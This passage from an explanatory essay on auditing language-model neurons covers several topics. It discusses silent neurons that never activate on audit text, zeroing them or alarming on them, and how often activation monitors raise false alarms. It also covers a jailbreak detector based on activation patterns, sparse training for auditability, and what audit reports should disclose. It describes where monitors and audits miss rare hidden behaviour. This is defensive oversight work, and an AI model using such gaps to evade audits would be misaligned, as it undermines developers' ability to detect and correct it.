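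Text is harder to search than images because a program can't change a word by a small amount, as it can a pixel. If even images built to activate more neurons look less natural, as Harel-Canada and colleagues' result suggests, many of the texts found this way will probably be gibberish. Gibberish can still be useful to an auditor, since a user could type it in.

### Removing silent neurons or watching for them

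An auditor could also make silent neurons harmless without explaining them. In a ReLU model, permanently setting them to zero doesn't change the model's output on the audit text, and it removes any effect, good or bad, that they would have had on other text. Alternatively, the developer could leave them in place and raise an alarm whenever one activates in use.

The auditor can use the audit itself to estimate how often either measure would affect users. The number of neurons that were active exactly once limits both how many silent neurons more text would activate and how often they would activate. With 200 such neurons in 20 million tokens, the auditor should expect at most about one activation of a silent neuron per 100,000 new tokens of the same kind. If conversations are 1,000 tokens long, removing the silent neurons would change something in at most about 1% of them, and an alarm would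 go off in the same conversations. This estimate fails if users write about subjects that the audit text left out.

If the audit text contained no Finnish, removing the neurons that were inactive on it may remove neurons that the model uses for Finnish. Removal also doesn't prevent behaviour that depends on a rare combination of commonly active neurons. In gated models, almost no neuron is ever exactly zero, so the auditor would have to remove neurons with small values. Kong and colleagues' experiment showed that many small negative values can together matter a great deal.

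Alarms that detect new neuron activity can also go off on harmless inputs. Ren and colleagues tested a related measure, the share of neurons that exceed the upper limit of their expected range. Ordinary test texts pushed 45% of Llama 2's neurons over the limit at least once. In decoder-only models, adding slightly altered texts raised the share by 21.8 percentage points when the model still got them right and by 22.6 when it got them wrong. An alarm based on this measure would hardly distinguish a harmless typing error from one that causes a wrong answer.

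Patterns across many neurons are more informative than a single unfamiliar neuron. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) used activation patterns to separate normal requests from jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, with an average accuracy of 93.61%. If the detector were equally accurate on both kinds of request and one request in 10,000 were a jailbreak, it would raise about 640 false alarms for each jailbreak. The detector was also trained on examples of jailbreaks, whereas an auditor looking for an unknown behaviour has no examples of it.

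### Training models with sparse weights

A developer could instead train a model that is easier to audit. If most weights are zero, each neuron reads only a few entries of the residual stream, so an auditor has fewer weights to examine when a neuron never activates. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim describe a neuron in the sparse code model that is active mostly on numbers and has just nine non-zero input weights, while an ordinary neuron has thousands. The rules for the nine weights are separate for numbers of one, two and three digits.

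Reliable pass rates were 15.0% and 9.6% in sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in dense ones, which is good evidence that this kind of training helps. About a quarter of the weights with the largest average effects passed. However, most non-zero weights still have no reliable rule, and a rule describes when a weight matters, not what it does. The weights with the smallest average effects were also the hardest to explain, and an auditor would expect to find anything connected with rare behaviour among them. The experiments used small models, so it is unknown how much this training would help larger models or reduce their performance.

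### What an audit report would have to include

Readers of an audit can't judge whether the auditor saw the relevant neurons from the number of explanations or their average score. A layer could have excellent explanations for 30% of its neurons and none for the rest. To assess a negative result, a reader needs some figures that are cheap to collect during the audit:

- the number of tokens and separate texts, and where they came from, including any targeted prompts
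- the rule for counting a neuron as active
- for each layer, the number of neurons that were never active, active exactly once, and active too rarely to explain
- how the explanations scored on new text with a realistic share of inactive tokens

Suppose an auditor reports that 2,000 of a layer's 10,000 neurons were silent over 100 million tokens and another 500 were active fewer than 20 times. Readers then know that the search of the explanations covered at most 75% of that layer, and that any silent neuron could still activate about three times in every 100 million tokens of similar text. The auditor can also use these counts to decide which neurons to examine by their weights and which kinds of text to try next.
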